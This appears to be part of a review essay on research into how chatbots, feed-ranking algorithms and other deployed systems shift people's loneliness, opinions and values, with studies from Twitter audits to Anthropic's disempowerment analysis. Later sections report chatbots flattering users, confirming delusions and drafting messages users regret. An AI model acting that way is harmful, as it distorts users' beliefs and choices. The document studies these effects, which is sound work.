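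Across all groups, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone had a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether it caused either change, and they mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Voice users were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, but this advantage shrank with longer use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot.

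People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the study lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so this comparison was not randomised. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours.

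In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. After a month, this had no discernible effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out all but very small average effects over that period. Participants felt better at first when they talked to the more relationship-seeking chatbot, but this effect faded with repetition. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, though the researchers had not randomised that comparison.

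It is not clear that chatbots relieve loneliness. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbot use reduced it in the short term. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia in which 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, so the possible harm in this trial was missing the benefit of human contact, which affects only people who would otherwise have sought it.

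In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed more when given a personal profile, so a chatbot that knows more about its user might also affect that person more strongly. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions remembered earlier conversations, some had the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and some had neither. Feelings of closeness, and views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and what they told the chatbot about themselves. But the researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

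Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the paper attributes to reduced contact with people. The analysis corrects statistically for the users who dropped out. However, users chose the service themselves rather than being assigned to it, so the study cannot establish whether the companion or something else in their lives led to the lower well-being.

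### When a chatbot argues back

A chatbot can also change people's minds by disagreeing with them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A GPT-4 model then answered those reasons with evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Tomašev and colleagues cite this result as evidence that AI can change minds.

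This effect lasted longer than any effect of flattery in the randomised trials described here, and it depended on the chatbot responding to each person's own reasons. The result suggests that the harm Cheng and colleagues found comes from how developers train and instruct a chatbot, rather than simply from asking a machine for advice.

It is less clear whether the result carries over to personal advice. Evidence can contradict a conspiracy theory, but it may not settle a quarrel over who should have cooked dinner, and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. The participants also had no choice of chatbot. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, when given a choice, preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. A company whose chatbot disagreed more might therefore help its users and still lose them, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

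### Writing that drifts towards the machine's

People can also absorb a chatbot's views without asking for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers set up to favour one side. The assistant's opinion affected what people wrote, according to 500 independent judges, and shifted their answers in a survey afterwards.

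This is a small-scale example of an induced preference shift, though it concerns an opinion rather than a deeply held value, and the researchers measured it straight after the task. They also deliberately biased the assistant. An assistant that favoured one side for everyone would make opinions more alike, as in the version of Tomašev and colleagues' model in which all assistants share the developer's values, while assistants that favoured each user's existing side would make opinions less alike. The experiment supports the claim that writing tools can influence opinion, and the direction depends on what the tool suggests.

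Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied the effects of a model's existing bias towards Western culture. They gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without the model's suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote. American participants gained more efficiency from the suggestions than Indian participants did.

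This fits the first two links well, because the model represented one group's culture poorly and its suggestions followed from that. The Indian writers gained less efficiency, which is a clear but modest disadvantage. Whether the change of style also harmed them depends on what they wanted from the text. Someone writing to an American employer might welcome it, while someone describing a family festival might find that the piece no longer sounds like her. If many people use such an assistant, readers could also find less variety, even if every writer is satisfied with her own text. An experiment with 118 people cannot show how much variety has been lost, but one of that size could test a remedy by giving some Indian writers an assistant trained on more Indian writing.

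## Experiments and audits of social media feeds

A social media feed can influence people through the order in which it shows posts, and companies usually set that order by predicting what each user will do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 combined predictions of ten kinds of behaviour, such as replying to a post, sharing it or spending at least two minutes on it. This method, called engagement ranking, relies on revealed preferences. A post moves up if the user is likely to reply to it, whether the reply would be grateful or angry.

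### Potato chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a company that ranks content by engagement to a party host. When a guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right. The paper's model assumes that the company wants only to make users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users and not from greed.

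Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. "System 2" is reflective and knows what she wants, while "system 1" reacts to whatever is in front of her. A post is worth *v* to her on average while she is still interested. Viewing any post means giving up *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each post she stays interested with probability *q*. Once her interest ends, further posts are worth nothing to her, but each has a probability *p* of appealing to system 1, which moves on to the next post before system 2 can stop. They call *p* the content's "moreishness".

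On average, then, she spends 1/(1 − *q*) posts on the site because she wants to be there and another *p*/(1 − *p*) on impulse. The expected length of her visit, *T*, and its net value to her, *S*, are

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If *S* would be negative, she stays away. Suppose that *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Content | Posts per visit, *T* | Value to the user, *S* |
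|---|---|---|
| Interest lasts 10 posts, no impulse (*q* = 9/10, *p* = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Interest lasts 14 posts, no impulse (*q* = 13/14, *p* = 0) | 14 | 7 |
| Interest lasts 10 posts, strong impulse (*q* = 9/10, *p* = 4/5) | 14 | 1 |
| Interest lasts 10 posts, stronger impulse (*q* = 9/10, *p* = 5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| Interest lasts 10 posts, very strong impulse (*q* = 9/10, *p* = 9/10) | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only the length of visits cannot tell the second row from the third. Both changes lengthen the visit from 10 posts to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other takes away most of the value she was getting. If the company keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until she gets nothing out of them, and then she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with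 no value. If more moreish posts are also better, the value she gets can rise at first and then fall, as in the four-attribute feed.

The model therefore implies that for some content, engagement is a good proxy for what users value, but it is hard to know which content. The model also defines what users value as what system 2 prefers. That fits the idea of values as what people would defend on reflection, though some people may judge their own amusements too harshly.

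Users might also correct a feed themselves by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would cost them. In one of his examples, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once she starts one of those songs she listens for a long time, so the service keeps offering them. To change this she has to turn down songs she would partly enjoy. If the service's other users like the singer enough to set its default, refusing is worth her while only if she looks ahead more than

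*r*(calm) / [*r*(calm) − *r*(singer)]

interactions, where *r* is how rewarding she finds each kind of music. With rewards of 10 and 8 she has to look 5 interactions ahead, and with rewards of 10 and 9 she has to look 10 ahead. If she is less patient than that, her best strategy is to accept what the service offers. Steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, which is also when she loses least by giving in.

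A button for showing disinterest reduces the burden, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If she would listen to the singer twice as long as to calm music, and pressing the button lowers her reward by 1 unit, the burden falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each option is and that the service knows how users behave. Nobody has yet measured this burden on real users.

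### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested how far Twitter's ranking departed from what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

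| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

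Comparing two selections of posts for the same person largely rules out the rival explanation that feeds are angry because people follow angry accounts. However, earlier recommendations may have influenced whom people followed.

Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, which supports the claim that the ranking misread users, but they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices for the feed as a whole (last two rows). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, and Milli and colleagues conclude that it served revealed preferences better than stated ones, particularly on politics. But the internal tests covered the whole feed, so they cannot show that the unwanted political tweets kept people there.

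The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. They also judged every tweet carefully, which people don't normally do when scrolling.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same roughly twenty tweets, choosing the ten that the person most wanted to see. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, less partisanship and more happiness than those Twitter selected.

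A drawback of the new feed was that nearly all its reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers felt no better about their opponents after seeing the new feed than after seeing Twitter's. People seem to mind hostility more when it is aimed at their own side, and a ranking that follows their ratings will reproduce this. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. The small pool of tweets may also have exaggerated the problem, because engagement ranking had selected about half of it and it may have held few civil tweets from opponents.

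In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young American adults to put together a news feed by hand. Each participant picked one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative), named the values that should guide that user's feed, then ranked posts from a pool of 15. The researchers compared the participants' rankings with a ranking of the same posts by their Facebook engagement, such as likes and shares.

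The hand-made feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random feeds did, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Participants must therefore have tended to favour posts that the engagement ranking placed low. Their feeds relied on more trustworthy sources but were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, so ranking by stated values did not create an echo chamber in this study.

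The results probably differ from the Twitter audit's because the tasks differed. Twitter users said what they themselves wanted to read, while these participants had just listed their principles and were designing a good feed for somebody else. A person may well think that a young conservative ought to see liberal arguments and still skip conservative ones in their own feed.

Kim and colleagues also selected people whose behavior differed from what they said they wanted. In a survey, participants had a minute to react to eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They qualified if they had engaged with a kind of low-quality news and then gave it one coin or none. According to the paper's dropout counts, 34 of the 38 people who got that far qualified, but the threshold was lenient. The average was 1.25 coins per post, so giving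 one coin is hardly a rejection. The study is better evidence of what people think a feed should contain than of how often they act against their own wishes.

### Changing the feed and measuring opinions

A feed that shows people angrier content does not necessarily make their politics angrier. In the best-known test, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but Guess and colleagues detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. Related studies on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, and research on YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence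 of "filter bubbles", in which a system shows people only what they already agree with.

A chronological feed is an imprecise test, because it changes the whole feed at once and leaves hostile posts in place. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of those posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model marked political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as support for undemocratic practices, opposition to cooperation between the parties and hostility towards the other party.

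After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved marked posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their original feeds. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. The ranges of plausible values, 0.2 to 4.1 and −4.8 to −0.2, both come close to zero. In surveys inside the feed, participants were also about 5 points less angry with fewer hostile posts and about 5 points angrier with more, but emotions did not differ significantly after the experiment ended.

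Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth, two points out of a hundred, to about three years of growing dislike between American parties. The comparison makes the change sound large and may mislead, since they measured it a day after the experiment and do not know whether it lasted. However, the experiment was randomised and used people's own feeds, and the result held for both parties.

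Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking as the company had built it. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. About a quarter already used the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The figures in the table are in standard deviations, and only the first four in the middle column are statistically significant.

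| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

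Among people who switched the algorithm on, 25 per cent thought the investigations were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm showed more political posts, especially conservative ones, and fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched it on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed.

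This suggests a new interpretation of the results from Facebook and Instagram. If an algorithm has its effect early, by influencing whom people follow, switching it off years later will change little. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from other users to begin with. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a wish for control. The effects also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

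The experiment is good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but weaker evidence that it misread anyone's values. A move to the right, like a move to the left, is not a harm in itself. To call it a harmful induced preference shift, one would need to know whether participants stood by their new views, and nobody asked them. It is also uncertain whether engagement ranking caused the shift, because the effects may depend on what a platform's owner prefers. However, an earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners, so Elon Musk's purchase of the company cannot be the whole explanation.

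### Why feeds change more than opinions do

These algorithms greatly change what people see. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, news organisations wrote 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked one. The changes in opinion were around a tenth of a standard deviation.

The length of the experiments may explain part of this. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers on the X study, told PsyPost that the effects were small by conventional standards but had appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used ranked feeds for years. That argument assumes that effects accumulate, but some may fade, as the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment apparently did.

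Results also depend on what researchers ask and when. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the study's authors works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change sooner than deeper political identities. A woman who has voted Republican for thirty years is unlikely to change her party over a summer, but she may have no settled view of a new criminal case. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions straight after each tweet, when an effect is easiest to find. Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes weeks or months into their experiment, so both results can be correct.

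Experiments on individuals also miss effects that an algorithm has on everyone at once. If one person gets a chronological feed, the people she follows are still writing for an audience that the algorithm selects. Milli and colleagues point out that Guess and colleagues' experiment could not capture this. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied one such process in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Hundreds of participants chose articles from a ranked list of news and could also highlight them, much as people like or share a post. Each choice affected the order that later participants saw.

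People with more extreme views highlighted more. In the engagement-driven version, highlighting an article raised its popularity as much as 101 ordinary clicks, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers had separate rankings. Articles that the more extreme readers liked therefore rose to the top of the list for moderates on the same side, who clicked on them partly because of their position. People's reading became more extreme and more divided than under a neutral ranking, though this did not require any individual to become more extreme. The researchers did not measure attitudes, and they deliberately chose an extreme weight of 101 to 1.

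A similar loop may operate on Reddit, but the evidence is only correlational. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) followed 10,000 posts on the site's public "popular" feed. A post with twice as many comments had 92 per cent higher odds of staying in the top 50 over the next two minutes. A post with twice the share of comments that were toxic or later removed had only 3 per cent higher odds of staying in the top 50, and 17 per cent higher odds of staying in the top ten. Posts in high positions also attracted a larger share of such comments, so prominence may cause hostile comments as much as it results from them.

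Effects across a whole society could be larger than these experiments found. That possibility leaves the question open, but it isn't evidence of harm. Having people leave a platform altogether is a stronger test than reordering their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, though leaving changes far more than the ranking of posts.

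### How far the four links hold

There is good evidence that engagement rankings leave out something people care about. Milli and colleagues note that platforms seldom observe users' stated preferences, and their audit found a gap between those preferences and the ranking for political tweets, but not for the feed as a whole. There is also good evidence that the ranking makes feeds angrier, because the same person at the same moment gets an angrier feed from the ranking than from chronological order. It is less clear why hostile posts rise. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones.

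The evidence for the third link is weaker. People felt somewhat angrier and sadder while scrolling and slightly colder towards the other party, but seven weeks of using X's algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on life satisfaction. Any harm would also fall partly on the people they had come to dislike, which none of these experiments measured.

Whether closing the gap would help depends on whose values the ranking uses. Ranking by each user's own ratings left hostility towards opponents roughly unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues reduced dislike by adding a value they had chosen, respect for democratic norms. Many users may share this value, since Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults said that platforms should not amplify divisive content. If so, users do not apply it when rating single posts, and a system that learned only from those ratings would miss it.

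A company might also know all this and still keep its ranking. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant loss of engagement when they moved hostile posts down, which suggests that the change could cost a company little. Participants whose feeds were changed this way liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, it is a fall of about a sixth, which would give a company that sells advertising a commercial reason to leave hostile posts in place.

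## Records of deployed systems in health care, courts and chatbots

Hospital files, court records and chat logs come from people with real illnesses, criminal charges and quarrels, but they do not show what would have happened to the same people under a different system. Researchers need a substitute for that comparison, and the best one, when possible, is to run a system again on the same files and change only one thing.

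### A health programme that selected patients by cost

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as additional nursing and easier appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, typical of software that affects millions of patients. The product predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems treated a high prediction as a sign of high need.

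Cost is a rough proxy for medical need because sick people usually need more treatment, but it counts only the care they receive. A woman who cannot get time off work to have her diabetes treated therefore looks less needy than an equally ill woman who sees a specialist every three months. Black patients in the United States have less access to care on average, and health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The software could produce this result even if it predicted costs accurately and did not use race as an input.

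Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers calculated this by replacing the healthiest White patients above the score threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients from just below it. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill.

They also tested the choice of target by training new models on the same records. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when a model predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence for the second link, because only the target had changed. The higher share is still well below 46.5 per cent, perhaps because records of illness also depend on access to care. A model trained on diagnoses will miss a woman's kidney disease, for example, if no doctor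 has diagnosed it.

The software's manufacturer then found the same bias in national data on about 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. The company's willingness to do this suggests that much of the problem came from a poor choice of target rather than a wish to keep Black patients out. Health systems do have some reason to look for expensive patients, however, because they run these programmes partly to avoid expensive treatment later.

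The case meets the four links better than most, but the evidence for the third is incomplete. The study shows which patients would have received a place, but not whose health worsened without one, and the benefit of a place depends on the help that comes with it. The 84 per cent reduction came from a test on existing data, so it does not show what hospitals later used.

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through software that supports decisions about patients. It told health providers to look for tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Providers who search this way could easily miss the cost-based software, because race was not among its inputs.

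### Judges also make mistakes

Finding a fault in an algorithm does not show that people would decide better without it. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, published in 2018, compares people with an algorithm in bail decisions in New York City. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote it, also helped build the model of feeds with "moreish" content, and Mullainathan worked on the health study.

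After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. One study used records of more than 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013 to build and test an algorithm that predicted this risk. Judges had released almost half of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, following the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by about 42 per cent without increasing failures to appear.

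Nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the fact that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random and that some judges are much more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was on record, and had the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare the outcomes with the stricter judge's, without guessing what anybody in jail would have done.

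A common criticism is that the study measures only one of a judge's aims. A judge might release a risky defendant because her children would otherwise go into care, and the study would count the release as a mistake if the defendant missed her court date. The researchers call this problem omitted-payoff bias. They checked some other aims and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. They could not check aims missing from the records, such as sparing a family hardship. Their algorithm therefore relies on a partial list of values, like the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

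The study is good evidence that judges misjudge facts, since they released many people who were very likely to miss court. It is weaker evidence that they misjudge values, because a surprising decision may reflect either a bad prediction or a good reason that nobody wrote down. It is also a simulation, and judges who received the algorithm's advice might not follow it. Even so, it weakens any claim that compares an imperfect system with a perfect decision-maker. An algorithm that wrongly keeps a defendant in jail does real harm, but replacing it with judges could leave more people wrongly jailed.

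### Did chatbot users' ideas become less varied?

Researchers who study chatbots from outside the companies cannot rerun a conversation with the same person or assign users at random, but they know when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Qiu and colleagues used these dates to look for early signs of lock-in, which in their mathematical model results from people and a chatbot trusting each other too much. They studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people held over a year on a website that gives access to ChatGPT's models.

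If chatbots learn ideas from their users and repeat them back, users' messages should become less varied over time, and the decline should speed up when a version trained on newer human data takes over. To measure variety, the researchers had a language model extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then arranged them in a tree running from broad groups to specific ideas. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

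Their main measure draws two concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If the tree has |*T*| concepts and that branch has |*B*|, diversity is

*D* = 1 − log E[|*T*| / |*B*|] / log |*T*|,

where E is the average over all pairs. *D* is 1 when all the concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are identical. It is very sensitive to exact repetition. In a tree of a million concepts, if one pair in a thousand is identical and the rest are unrelated, *D* is already down to about 0.5. A news story that many people ask about could therefore lower the measure without changing what anyone values.

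Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. A general narrowing of ideas should have lowered it in both groups. People may have shifted some kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference.

They then used a regression kink design, which tests whether the slope of a trend changes at a known date. Most other influences on people's messages change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of an update suggests that the update contributed to it. Three updates had enough data before and after them, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three. The result for the later GPT-3.5 update depended on the measure, and one alternative showed a change in the opposite direction, though it was not statistically significant.

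A change in who was using the site could also bend the overall trend, so the researchers looked at changes within individuals too, using the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusting for time, language and several other factors. All six estimates pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Those two used measures that the researchers regard as secondary because they ignore most of the tree. The estimate on the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.07).

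The results are consistent with a feedback loop but only weakly support one. A new version may write better essays or refuse different requests, and people may then use it for other things. That would change the trend when the version is released, even if the model had learned nothing from its users' opinions. The messages also show what people asked about rather than what they believed. Someone who asks twenty questions about one abortion ruling produces very repetitive data, although she may be reconsidering her views. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early and suggest a better test, in which a browser extension would alter chatbots' replies for randomly chosen users.

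### Beliefs, judgements and decisions in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger and more recent set of conversations, about 1.5 million from one week of December 2025 on the consumer site of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The paper comes from Anthropic and two outside research groups. To protect privacy, language models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries of common patterns.

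The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Values here are deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences. These principles are seldom visible in a chat log, so the study mainly measures *potential* for disempowerment, which means that a conversation is of a kind that could disempower someone. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

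| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a mild case, Claude might leave a wrong statistic uncorrected. In a severe one, it might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or a user might say that she trusts only Claude's moral guidance. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate there was about 8 per cent in the paper and 9.5 per cent in the company's chart, compared with under 1 per cent for software development.

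The most common way Claude could distort beliefs was by agreeing with what the user already thought, and the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. When a woman asks whether her boyfriend's silence is manipulative, Claude has only her account, and a confident "yes" could mislead her even if Claude understands her values perfectly. Potential distortion of values often involved Claude judging someone's character, with labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Potential distortion of actions usually involved Claude writing a complete script for a personal message.

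The severe rates are low, but they can still involve many people. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. Low rates are also hard to measure. In this sample, 0.076 per cent is 1,140 conversations, and about 750 of them would be errors if the classifier had wrongly marked just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure, rating a moderate case as severe counts as a success. They warn against treating the rates as precise.

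They also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user reporting that she had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about one in 2,100) and for actions in 0.018 per cent (about one in 5,600). Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Such regret is a fairly direct sign that an action did not fit the user's values, and it is closer to the claimed harm than a lower rating for a chatbot. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements, but a user who regrets a judgement months later has little reason to return to the conversation and report it.

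Even when a user regrets sending a message that Claude wrote, her regret does not show what would have happened without Claude. She might have written something worse herself in the middle of the quarrel, or asked a friend who gave her the same advice. Users in these conversations usually asked for a verdict or a script, and seldom pushed back against what they got. Anthropic concludes that making Claude less sycophantic is necessary but will not solve the problem on its own.

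### Ratings before and after regret

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. This agrees with the chatbot trials, in which people rated flattering replies more highly.

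Users gave below-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. This is partly a result of the method, because expressed regret was a common sign of such cases, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. Ratings stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. Companies could therefore learn about some harms by asking users for ratings later, but they would still miss harms to users who had not discovered that they were wrong.

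Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, reproduced this preference. They used best-of-*n* sampling, with up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Raising *n* changed the frequency of such answers little. The reward model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference, but it did not reduce disempowering answers much either, even when a better reply was available. The prompts were unusual, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the true effect is uncertain.

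In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was spread over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss private matters. The mix of ratings may also have changed, because users complain less about code when a model makes fewer coding errors, which leaves personal conversations as a larger share of the total. The records are not enough to separate these explanations.

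Anthropic has an interest in how its product appears, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to check the ratings. It published the instructions it gave the classifiers, so another company could run the same analysis on its own chatbot. But different chatbots may attract different users, so a difference in rates could reflect the users as much as the models.

### Nineteen people who became deluded

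Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied a much smaller group for whom the harm was more evident. They obtained 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who had experienced psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or a new branch of mathematics, and others believed a chatbot was conscious and in love with them. One person died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Reporters had investigated some of the cases and confirmed events recorded in the logs.

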